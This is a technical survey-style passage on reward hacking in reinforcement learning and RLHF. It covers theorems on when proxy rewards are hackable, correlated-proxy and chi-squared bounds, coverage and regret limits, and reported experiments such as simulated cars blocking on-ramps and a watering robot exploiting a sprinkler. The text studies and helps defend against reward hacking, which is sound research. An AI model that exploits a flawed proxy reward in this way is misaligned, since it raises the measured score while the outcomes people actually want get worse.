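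Equivalence is a demanding alternative. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards order all policies identically only if a combination of three operations turns one into the other. The operations are multiplication by a positive number, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Potential shaping chooses a function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These terms cancel along a trajectory, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average. In the one-step description of language-model training, this leaves only proxies of the form

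r̂(x, y) = k · r(x, y) + c(x),

with the same positive k for every prompt.

A reward model that ranks the responses to each prompt correctly may still violate this condition. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has a good response and a bad one. The true rewards of the two responses differ by 1 on both prompts, but the proxy rewards differ by 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. If the probability that the policy gives the good response rises by 0.1 on the first prompt and falls by 0.2 on the second, the average proxy reward rises by 0.05 and the average true reward falls by 0.05.

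### Smaller sets that the theorem still covers

Corollary 1 of Skalse and colleagues applies the theorem to the set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The theorem applies because the policies that give every action positive probability form an open set.

For policies that can also depend on the past, they give a shorter argument. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A mixed policy can toss a biased coin at the start of each episode and follow either the best or the worst policy for the whole episode. Its return under each reward is linear in the coin's bias, the probability of following the best policy. Any other policy π matches the return of a mixture with bias a under r₁ and one with bias b under r₂. If a and b differed, the mixture with a bias halfway between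 them would do better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts unhackability. So a must equal b for every policy, which makes the rewards equivalent. This argument fails for stationary policies because they can't depend on an earlier coin toss.

Corollary 2 shows that disagreements cannot be confined to poor or highly random policies, which good training would avoid. It covers the policies whose return is within some ε > 0 of the maximum, and also nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give some action a probability of at least δ, for any δ below 1. Both sets contain open sets. For the near-optimal policies, mixing a little uniform randomness into an optimal policy gives every action positive probability. If the mixture is slight enough, the return is still strictly within ε of the maximum, so sufficiently small further changes stay in the set. For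 the nearly deterministic policies, the same argument starts from a deterministic policy and randomises with a probability below 1 − δ. The published proof states this last condition the wrong way round, but the corollary holds.

For example, a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95 is nearly deterministic and has an average proxy reward of 0.987, close to the maximum of 1. Moving 0.01 of probability from B to C raises the average proxy reward to 0.989 and lowers the average true reward from 0.045 to 0.035.

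The same reasoning covers a set that matters more in RLHF, the policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most κ. If the reference policy gives every response positive probability, the divergence is continuous in the policy and zero at the reference, so the set contains all policies close enough to the reference. It therefore contains an open set for any κ > 0. If the reference policy never gives some responses, neither does any policy with finite divergence from it, and the theorem applies to the remaining responses.

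In the example, moving a very small probability ε from B to C produces a KL divergence of about 56ε². For the larger move of 0.005, the exact divergence is 0.0012. If the KL limit κ is one millionth, the policy can still move a probability of 0.00013 from B to C, which raises the proxy return by 0.00003 and lowers the true return by 0.00013. A tight KL limit therefore makes such losses small but does not prevent them. A KL penalty does not prevent them either, because near the reference policy the penalty grows with the square of the change, while the reward changes in proportion to it. With β = 0.1, the original move of 0.005 still raises the penalised proxy objective by about 0.0009.

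### Consequences for convergence theorems

Many convergence proofs, including that of Agarwal and colleagues for softmax policy gradient, begin by showing that no update lowers the return under the proxy reward used for training. But unless the proxy is equivalent to the true reward, every open set of policies contains pairs in which the policy with the higher proxy return has the lower true return.

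Proving that monotone improvement in the proxy gives monotone improvement in the true reward therefore requires a further assumption. The assumption might limit the reward errors, the policies that training can reach, or the directions in which it moves. In the three-response example, exact policy gradient kept raising the proxy reward while the true reward fell from 0.99 to below 0.05. Corollary 2 shows that even when the proxy return is within ε of its maximum, closing the remaining gap may lower the true return.

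Theorem 4.3 of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that the optimal policy for a corrected proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The paper concludes from this that the corrected proxy and the true reward are unhackable, but its argument compares only these two policies. The true reward could still fall and then recover as training moves from the reference policy to the optimal one.

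### A strict and symmetric definition

Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as arguably too strict, partly because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. A policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return is enough to make a pair of rewards hackable, even if training would never find that policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple policies with low proxy returns and high true returns are more worrying, because training may find them early and lead developers to trust the proxy before the true reward starts to fall.

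Considering only sequences of policies with rising proxy returns would not remove the symmetry. If a pair is hackable, the two policies that show this already form such a sequence when ordered by increasing proxy return. To exclude unlikely cases, a definition would have to account for how likely training is to visit each policy.

The definition also ignores the size of a disagreement. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward except that it scores one response a millionth too high, and the other responses do not all have the same reward. The pair is hackable, although a policy that maximises the proxy loses at most a millionth in true reward. A proxy that is the negative of the true reward is also hackable. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that a definition of reward hacking should exclude rewards like this negative, which were never reasonable proxies, and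 call unhackability "clearly too restrictive".

Because the definition is this strict, the theorem is compatible with the guarantees for learned rewards, in which the loss shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A reward fitted to finite data practically never equals k · r(x, y) + c(x) exactly. The proxy therefore remains hackable at every sample size, even as the possible loss approaches zero.

A hackable pair need not lead to reward hacking, as Skalse and colleagues stress. For example, when natural policy gradient optimizes a proxy that correctly ranks all the responses to a single prompt, each update multiplies the response probabilities by factors that increase with the true reward, so the average true reward never falls. The rewards fitted with the wrong link function are such a proxy, but they still form a hackable pair with the true reward because the two disagree about the steady and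 risky policies.

They therefore go too far when they write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim follows from the theorem, but the second would also require showing that training visits the misordered policies and that the resulting losses matter. Their practical advice is more modest. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They also noted in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

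Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, argues that hacking is inevitable for a different reason, one that does involve large losses. When the space of tasks is large and samples are finite, the samples systematically include too few of the rare states where the loss is high. Nayebi concludes that human oversight should concentrate on safety-critical cases rather than cover everything evenly.

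### A proof by gradients, and policies with few parameters

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves Theorem 1 differently. The paper is mainly about agents that plan with the right reward but a wrong model of how the environment responds to their actions. Return is not linear in the transition probabilities, so the proof by Skalse and colleagues does not apply to this case. The paper instead compares the gradients of the two returns with respect to the action probabilities.

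Suppose that at some policy in the open set, the two gradients are nonzero and do not point in the same direction. Then some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If the gradients lie on different lines, there is a direction in which the first return has slope 1 and the second has slope −1. If they point in opposite directions, moving along the first gradient raises the first return and lowers the second. In either case, short steps forwards and backwards along that direction give two policies that the two returns rank in opposite orders.

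The harder case is when the gradients point the same way throughout the open set. The returns then agree on small changes to the policy, and the proof must extend this to large ones. Each return is a rational function of the action probabilities, because it comes from solving the equations that relate each state's value to the values of its successors. If two such functions have gradients along the same line on a small open set, they do so at every policy that gives all actions positive probability. The paper also shows that these gradients are never zero, so they cannot switch from the same direction to opposite directions.

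Now suppose two policies have the same return under the first function. In the space of visit counts, the policies with that return form a flat slice through a convex set, so a path within the slice connects the two. The path is always perpendicular to the first gradient and hence to the second, so the second return does not change along it either. The second return is therefore a function of the first. It increases with the first because the gradients point the same way, so the two returns order all policies identically. Theorem 1 is the special case in which the returns come from two rewards in the same environment.

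The gradient method is useful for language models because Theorem 1 does not directly apply to them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prompt has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, but a model might have only 7 billion parameters, so its policies form a thin surface that contains no open set of the space of all policies. The first part of the gradient proof still works with gradients taken with respect to the parameters. If the gradients of the proxy and true returns are nonzero and point in different directions at some parameter setting, some small change in the parameters raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

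For the gradients to point the same way at a given setting, there must be a positive number k such that

E[(r̂(x, y) − k · r(x, y)) · ∇ log π(y | x)] = 0.

This is one equation for each parameter, with only k free to adjust. Billions of such equations are very unlikely to all hold at every setting, but nobody can check them for a real model because the true reward is unobserved.

Suppose a log-linear policy responds to a single prompt, its logits are weighted sums of d features, and the proxy and true rewards are weighted sums of the same features, with weights ŵ and w. The gradients of the expected proxy and true rewards with respect to the policy's parameters are then Cŵ and Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of the features under the policy. If no combination of the features is constant across responses, C is invertible, and the gradients point the same way only when ŵ is a positive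 multiple of w. With two or more features, any other nonzero ŵ gives a hackable pair, even if d is far smaller than the number of responses.

The second part of the gradient proof can fail for restricted policy classes. With a single parameter, for example, both returns may peak at the same parameter value but fall off at different rates on either side. Their slopes always have the same sign, but the returns may still rank a policy to the left of the peak and one to the right in opposite orders, because no path of equal return connects the two sides.

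A small policy class can also make a bad proxy harmless. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* illustrates this with policies that choose between two actions in each of three states, taking the first action with the same probability θ in every state. For one pair of different transition models, both returns rise with θ, so the two models order these policies identically. For another pair, one return rises with θ while the other falls when θ is below about 0.3. The penalised optima π_β in the three-response example also form a one-parameter class. The two rewards order them identically for β above about 0.16, but at lower values the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises.

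Suppose instead that a model cannot distinguish B from C and always gives them in the ratio 9 to 1, as the reference policy does. It can vary only how often it gives A. B and C then average a proxy reward of 0.82 and a true reward of 0.9. Both averages are above A's 0.5, so the two rewards are equivalent on this class, and a policy that never gives A earns a true reward of 0.9. A more capable model that can tell B from C can reach policies that make the same proxy hackable. Enlarging a policy class can create misordered pairs but can never remove one.

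## Smaller sets of policies and weaker definitions of reward hacking

The impossibility theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. Getting a useful guarantee from an imperfect proxy therefore requires either considering fewer policies or counting fewer disagreements as hacking.

### Finite sets of policies

Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues applies to finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. For any reward r₁, there is a nontrivial reward r₂ such that r₁ and r₂ are unhackable but not equivalent.

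The proof gradually changes the reward from r₁ to −r₁, which reverses every strict ranking of two policies. Returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, and there is a first moment when a pair that r₁ ranks strictly becomes tied. The proof takes r₂ to be the reward at that moment. The two rewards are not equivalent, because r₂ has a tie that r₁ lacks, and they are not hackable, because no ranking has reversed yet.

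In the three-response example, the ranking depends only on the differences between the responses' rewards, not on their overall scale, so each reward function can be pictured as a direction in a plane. Rotating the true reward, (0.5, 1, 0) for A, B and C, by 30 degrees one way makes A tie with C, as in the proxy (0, 1, 0). Rotating it 30 degrees the other way makes A tie with B, as in (1, 1, 0). Both proxies are unhackable on the three deterministic policies. The example's actual proxy is 113 degrees from the true reward, far enough to reverse the ranking of A and C and then that of B and C.

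The rotation must avoid trivial rewards, under which all the policies tie. Skalse and colleagues assumed that this is possible whenever two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this condition by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, every difference in return is a multiple of the same number, so a reward that makes one pair tie makes them all tie. For example, a nontrivial reward on the set {A, B} ranks either A or B higher, so any two such rewards are equivalent or hackable. The same is true if the set also includes mixtures of A and B. The original proof used the number of independent visit-count vectors, which is always two for two different policies, when it needed the number of independent differences between those vectors, which is only one. The correction rules out few sets of practical interest.

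A training run also visits a finite number of policies, so the theorem technically applies to it. However, the theorem's proxy is constructed for a given set of policies, but in training the proxy determines which policies come next. The construction also starts from the true reward, which nobody observes.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the definition of hacking to the policies along a training path. The proxy is the share of answers that an automatic checker accepts, and the true reward is the share that are correct. Training follows the gradient of the proxy, so any fall in correctness comes with a rise in acceptance, and the policies before and after the fall form a hackable pair. The share of wrong answers among accepted ones can grow without creating such a pair. For example, if acceptance rises from 33% to 50% of all answers and accepted wrong answers rise from 3% to 10%,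 the wrong share of accepted answers more than doubles, but correct answers also rise, from 30% to 40%. In the three-response example, the proxy and the true reward rank the first 700 or so policies of exact policy gradient in the same order, and hackable pairs appear only after that.

### Simplifications

One way to look for a safe proxy is to make the true reward coarser. Skalse and colleagues call r₂ a simplification of r₁ if r₂ keeps every tie in r₁, adds at least one more, and never reverses a strict ranking. On the three deterministic policies, the reward (0, 1, 0) is a simplification of the true reward.

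Unhackability is a looser condition than simplification because it also lets a proxy break ties in the true reward. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy omits the kitchen and all rooms are worth 1. The owner is indifferent between a clean kitchen and a clean bedroom, but the proxy gives the bedroom a higher return, so the proxy is unhackable but not a simplification. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 4, 2 and 1, the eight deterministic policies have returns from 0 to 7. The same proxy is then a simplification, because omitting the kitchen only merges neighbouring returns in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on).

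Theorem 3 shows that a nontrivial simplification exists exactly when T ≤ D − 2. Here D is the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and T is the number of independent directions in which visit counts differ between policies that tie under r₁.

The reasoning is similar to that for Theorem 2. The ranking depends on D components of the reward, and keeping the existing ties imposes T constraints on them. If this leaves only one degree of freedom, the candidates are all multiples of r₁, which preserve the ranking, reverse it or make every policy tie. If it leaves two or more, r₁ can rotate to −r₁ without becoming trivial, and a new tie appears on the way. The published theorem again counts independent visit-count vectors instead of independent differences between them, which makes D one too large.

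An environment with two states and two actions shows how the test works. Action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 to state 1, the agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always take action 0, always take action 1, stay in the current state, or switch at every step. Their visit counts lie in a plane, so D is 2, and working them out shows that the returns under any reward satisfy

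V(switch) + 3 · V(stay) = 2 · V(always 0) + 2 · V(always 1).

This equation rules out some rankings. For example, "stay" and "switch" cannot both beat the other two policies. Skalse and colleagues found by computer that rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orderings, and that for each of these, exactly two pairs of policies can be made to tie without making all four tie.

Geometry explains both numbers. The reward is again a direction in a plane, and each of the six pairs of policies ties in two opposite directions. These 12 directions divide the circle into 12 arcs, one for each possible ordering, with a tie at either end of each arc. For example, the two lowest policies in the ordering always 0 < stay < always 1 < switch tie when actions 0 and 1 have rewards of 0 and 3 in state 0, and of 2 and 1 in state 1. The four returns are then 1, 1, 3 and 5. The middle two policies cannot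 tie while the rest of the ordering holds, because the equation would then put "switch" below "always 0".

Once one pair ties, T is 1 and the test rules out any further simplification. This is correct, because the equation forces all four policies to tie if any three do. If D were 3, as in the published count, the test would wrongly predict another simplification.

### Randomising undoes the gain

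These results are fragile because adding a single randomized policy can make a proxy hackable. The proxy (0, 1, 0) is unhackable on the three deterministic policies. A policy that gives B 40% of the time and C 60% of the time earns 0.4 under both this proxy and the true reward, while always giving A earns 0 under the proxy and 0.5 under the true reward. The mixture therefore scores higher than A under the proxy but lower under the true reward. The same happens with any mixture of B and C in which B's share is positive but below one half.

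Mixtures of A and C do no harm because they all earn 0 under the proxy and at most 0.5 under the true reward, so B still ranks first under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues give a similar pair of infinite sets, only one of which allows a simplification, but do not settle which infinite sets without open subsets are safe.

A language model with a softmax output gives every token a positive probability, so a result about deterministic policies does not apply to any of the policies the model passes through in training. Developers can make the finished model deterministic by always choosing the most likely token, but the policies compared during training are still randomised.

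### Ignoring small or unlikely disagreements

The alternative is to keep the full set of policies and relax the definition. Skalse and colleagues sketch two ways to do this. Under approximate unhackability, a misordered pair of policies counts only if their true returns differ by more than some ε. Probabilistic unhackability would depend on how many pairs are misordered, weighted by how likely training is to encounter them.

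*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops an approximate version for agents with a wrong model of their environment. A pair of policies counts only if each policy beats the other by more than ε under one of the two returns. The same idea works for rewards. If the proxy is within δ of the true reward at every step, the two returns of any policy differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), so no pair counts when ε is at least that large. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this rules out such pairs up to an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of 100. For transition probabilities that are off by up to 0.01, with rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's limit is only 11, because errors in predicting the next state compound.

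The three-response example fails this relaxed test for any ε below 0.5, since A's true reward is 0.5 higher than C's but its proxy reward is 0.5 lower. The guarantee requires a worst-case bound on the reward error, which a finite set of comparisons does not provide.

The probabilistic version would require a model of the training algorithm. Near the reference policy, 63% of the directions that raise the proxy reward lower the true reward, but policy gradient moves in a direction that raises both.

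### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues relax the definition differently. They require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, but the two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. This requirement is based on how people choose proxies. A designer who wants to improve traffic flow, for example, might reward average speed because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving.

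Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with an optimal policy for it. In the traffic simulator, a policy trained on average speed made autonomous cars block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

In the three-response example, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy is about 0.65. The policy that maximises the proxy always gives C, which lowers the true reward from 0.54 to 0, so this proxy is hackable under the new definition too. A reward model that generalises well to fresh responses from the reference policy will usually have a positive correlation with the true reward, so passing a normal validation test does not rule out hacking.

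Comparisons determine each prompt's reward only up to an arbitrary constant c(x), and this constant changes the correlation. For a learned reward model, it therefore makes sense to subtract each prompt's average reward under the reference policy before computing the correlation.

### A lower bound on the true reward

The correlation also yields a guarantee. Call it q, and rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The rescaled proxy equals q times the rescaled true reward plus √(1 − q²) times a remainder, which has variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from π_ref to π can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ², where

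χ² = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1, with y drawn from π.

Let Δr and Δr̂ be the resulting changes in average true and proxy reward, and σ_r and σ_r̂ the standard deviations under the reference policy. Rearranging gives the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues:

Δr/σ_r ≥ (1/q) · (Δr̂/σ_r̂ − √((1 − q²) · χ²)).

In multi-step problems, normalised visit counts replace response probabilities. The bound requires that π never do anything the reference policy never does.

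This suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_r̂ · √(1 − q²). If a policy has a higher value on this objective than the reference policy, its true reward is higher too. The guarantee does not require training to converge, because the bound holds for every policy and not just for the optimum. For the example, the bound gives the following:

| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
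|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 10.1 | at least +0.08 | +0.46 |
| Always C | 99 | at least −0.66 | −0.54 |
| Optimum with the χ² penalty | 9.6 | at least +0.17 | +0.285 |

The optimum gives B 82.5% of the time and C 17.5%, for a true reward of 0.825. With the usual KL penalty, no choice of β yields an optimum with a true reward above 0.61. The χ² penalty does better because it grows faster as a response becomes rarer under the reference policy. A policy that always gives C has 1.9 times the KL divergence of one that always gives B, but 3.1 times the √χ².

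Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation. Writing a for Δr̂/σ_r̂, their bound is

Δr/σ_r ≥ q · a − √(1 − q²) · √(χ² − a²).

This bound is never weaker than the earlier one. It guarantees the full improvement of 0.285 for the policy in the last row of the table.

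Long responses make both bounds much less useful. If token choices are independent and each has a χ² of 0.1, the χ² for 100 tokens is 1.1^100 − 1, or about 13,800. With a correlation of 0.65, the proxy reward would then have to rise by about 89 standard deviations before Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guaranteed any improvement.

### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition and their penalty in the traffic simulator and four other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omitted the political damage from lockdowns. In a diabetes simulator, it prioritized reducing the cost of insulin over the patient's health. For RLHF, they used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In a simple grid world, a robot that waters tomatoes could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that made all the plants look watered.

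In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and training without a penalty ended with less true reward than the reference policy had earned. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty coefficient for each method (traffic and glucose in thousands):

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts |
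|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Much of the gain outside RLHF came from penalising visit counts instead of action probabilities. In the glucose simulator, a KL penalty on visit counts scored −48.9, almost as good as the χ² penalty. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails, in general, to guarantee an improvement.

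For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, a penalty on whole responses is the same as a penalty on visit counts, so the RLHF experiment compares only χ² with KL. The difference between them was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The larger reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy trained for long enough could hack it too. They expect visit counts to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

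### What each definition counts as hacking

If an optimised policy beats the reference policy on the proxy but earns less true reward, the two policies form a hackable pair. Hacking in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues therefore normally implies hackability in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. The converse is false, as some variations on the example show:

| Proxy | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
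|---|---|---|
| The example's proxy | Hackable | Hackable |
| The true reward with C overrated by a millionth | Hackable | Not hackable |
| The negative of the true reward | Hackable | Not a proxy |
| The example's proxy, if C's true reward were 0.6 | Hackable | Not hackable |

The second and third rows support the newer definition, but the last row shows a drawback. Policy gradient would still pass through policies that nearly always give B, with a true reward close to 1, before ending at C with 0.6. This loss of about 0.4 does not count as hacking because the reference policy's true reward is only 0.546. Under this definition, a weaker reference policy allows more such losses.

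*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that a hackable pair of reward functions does not tell us whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic. Comparing that policy with the reference policy shows whether training made things worse, but a tiny loss and a disaster still both count as hacking.

### Whether anyone can check the guarantee

A single pair of policies that two rewards rank in opposite orders proves that the rewards are hackable. Proving that they are unhackable requires knowing the true return of every policy in the set accurately enough to rank them all. For a few saved versions of a model, developers could estimate these returns from human evaluations, but then they could choose the best version and would not need the guarantee.

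The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues requires less information: the proxy's improvement, χ² and the correlation. The proxy's improvement is easy to measure. To estimate χ² for a language model, one can average π(y)/π_ref(y) over sampled responses, although a few responses with enormous ratios may dominate the average. In the other environments, a separate network must estimate the ratios. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, and that the resulting policies still visited states and actions that the reference policy never visits, where the bound does not apply.

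The correlation is the hardest part to choose because it involves the true reward, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen correlation ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They also note that Laidlaw and colleagues selected the penalty by its effect on the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

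Errors in the estimated correlation can undo the guarantee. If developers believed that the correlation in the example was 0.97 instead of 0.65, λ would be about a third as large, and the penalised optimum would earn a true reward of 0.52, less than the reference policy. Such a mistake would be easy to make even if raters could report exact true rewards. In a sample of 100 responses from the reference policy, there is a 37% chance that none would be C. Since the proxy ranks A and B correctly and two points always lie on a line, the estimated correlation would then be exactly 1. The formula would set the penalty to zero, and the optimal policy would always give C.

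## How much true reward a wrong reward model can cost

A policy trained on a hackable proxy may lose almost no true reward or nearly all of it. The loss depends on how large the reward model's errors are and how often the trained policy gives the affected responses.

### Errors that are small everywhere

Let e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) be the proxy's error, and suppose it lies between −δ and δ for every response. The two reward errors in the three-part split of the loss then add up to at most 2δ. If training delivers a policy π̂ within ε of the proxy's maximum,

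J(r, π̂) ≥ J(r, π_best) − ε − 2δ.

The KL penalty gives a tighter bound if training finds the exact optimum. For small errors, the loss is then about Var(e)/(2β), as in the faster rates for reward learning. The exact formula replaces Var(e) with a weighted average of the error's variance under policies proportional to π_best · exp(s · e/β), for s from 0 to 1. Since the error lies in an interval of length 2δ, its variance under each of these policies is at most δ², so the loss is at most δ²/(2β). For δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is 0.0005, compared with 0.02 from the first bound.

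Neither bound helps in the three-response example. The proxy reward is 1 too high for C and 0.2 too low for B, so δ is 0.6 even after the best constant shift. The first bound is then 1.2, which is more than the range of the true reward.

### Average errors and coverage

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, start instead from the proxy's average error on its training data and bound how far it can grow when the policy moves. Suppose the reference policy generated the training responses, and let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). The two objectives differ by the average error over π, which is an average over π_ref with weights w, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

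|J(r̂, π) − J(r, π)| = |E_ref[w · e]| ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) · √(E_ref[e²]) = √(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error).

Here χ² is the same distance from the reference policy as in the bound for correlated proxies. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.117. The table applies the bound to the optimum of the penalised proxy objective for several values of β:

| β | KL from reference | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy minus true | Bound on the difference |
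|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.532 | 0.540 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.543 | 0.551 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.628 | 0.599 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.806 | 0.539 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 3.85 | 0.970 | 0.143 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The bound is almost six times the actual difference at β = 0.2, but only 1.2 times at β = 0.05. Cauchy-Schwarz is exact when the error is proportional to w. The error is nearly proportional to w at β = 0.05, because the policy gives C 86 times as often as the reference policy does, and C also has by far the largest error.

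A small gap between the rewards does not prove that training helped. For that, the proxy reward must rise by more than the error could account for. Measuring both rewards relative to the reference policy gives

Δr ≥ Δr̂ − (standard deviation of e) · √χ².

By Cauchy-Schwarz again, Δr̂ is at most the standard deviation of r̂ times √χ². This version can therefore guarantee an improvement only if the errors vary less than the proxy's own scores do, over ordinary responses. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.116 for the errors and 0.098 for the scores, so it never guarantees one, for any policy. An error that looks small on a scale from 0 to 1 may still be larger than the differences the reward model is supposed to detect. (The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues did guarantee an improvement here, because it uses the correlation between the two rewards.)

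Long responses weaken this bound too. In the earlier 100-token example, χ² is about 13,800 and the factor √(1 + χ²) is about 117, so the bound allows a difference of more than 1 even when the root-mean-square error is 0.01. If the prompts also change between reward training and use, Tang and colleagues multiply the factor for policies by a similar one for prompts. For example, if one kind of prompt makes up 1% of the training prompts but 20% of those in use, the factor for prompts is about 2.2.

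The full theorem starts from the average that developers observe over sampled prompts and responses. Developers often clip the log-ratios in the KL penalty to a range from −τ to τ, so that a few extreme responses do not dominate this average. The observed average then differs from J(r, π) by at most the sum of a sampling error, the reward error above and a bias from clipping. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1 and τ = 5, the sampling error is at most 0.044 with 95% confidence. Picking the best of 100 saved models on the same sample raises this bound to 0.066. More samples shrink only the sampling error, and they cannot reveal a flaw in the reward model because the same model scores them.

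### The penalised optimum as the penalty weakens

In the table, the proxy reward rises all the way down while the true reward rises and then falls. Differentiating the averages under π_β with respect to 1/β shows why:

- the average proxy reward changes at the rate Var(r̂), which is never negative;
- the average true reward changes at the rate Cov(r, r̂).

Both the variance and the covariance are computed over responses from π_β, the current optimum. Weakening the penalty therefore raises the true reward as long as the two rewards are positively correlated over those responses. In the example, the correlation is 0.65 under the reference policy. It falls to zero at β ≈ 0.16, where the true reward peaks at 0.605, and to −0.44 at β = 0.1. No test on responses from the reference policy alone would locate this peak, so developers would need human judgements of responses from the trained policy.

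The same calculation applies when developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends such resets because the KL term can dominate the loss and make the updates very small. Suppose the reward model stays fixed and training solves each stage exactly. Each stage then multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r̂/β) and renormalizes, like a natural policy gradient update with step size 1/β. After t stages, the policy is the optimum for the original reference policy with penalty β/t. Five stages at β = 1 therefore lead to the row for β = 0.2, and twenty lead to the row for β = 0.05, although the first stage has a divergence of only 0.006. Resets speed up convergence to the proxy's optimum, and the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to a fixed reference.

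Real training solves each stage only approximately, and the path it takes may affect the result. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets improved results on a summarisation task. They attribute this to training settling in flatter regions of the objective, where the reward model was more accurate. The exact calculation omits this effect, so it does not show that resets are harmful in practice, only that a large β gives no lasting protection once the reference policy moves.

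### When low training error permits high regret

The coverage bound applies to a given policy, but training picks the policy after the reward model has made its errors, and tends to pick one whose reward the model overestimates. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, therefore consider every reward model with a low average error. They measure the average absolute error as a fraction of the true reward's range, and regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe for an error level ε and a regret level L if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with an average error of at most ε has regret below L.

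Any distribution that gives every state and action positive probability is safe if ε is small enough. For a single prompt without a penalty, ε is small enough if it is below L/√2 times the probability of the rarest response. With 10^470 possible responses, the rarest has a probability of at most 10^−470, and nobody can train a reward model to that accuracy. Fluri and colleagues show that their general version of this condition is tight up to a factor of √2.

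They also prove that, without a penalty, a distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. In the three-response example with L = 0.5, always giving A has a regret of 0.5, and a reward model can make A tie with B by overrating A or underrating B by 0.5. Always giving C has a regret of 1, and overrating C by 1 makes it tie with B. A distribution is therefore safe exactly when A and B each have a probability above 2ε and C has one above ε.

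The reference policy's distribution is safe only for ε below 0.01, because C is rare, and the proxy in the example has an average error of 0.028, which is above that limit. A dataset with 40% A, 40% B and 20% C would be safe for any ε below 0.2, so the reward model's average error could be twenty times as large. No dataset is safe for ε of 0.2 or more. The inequalities depend on the true reward, so developers can't compute them for a real task.

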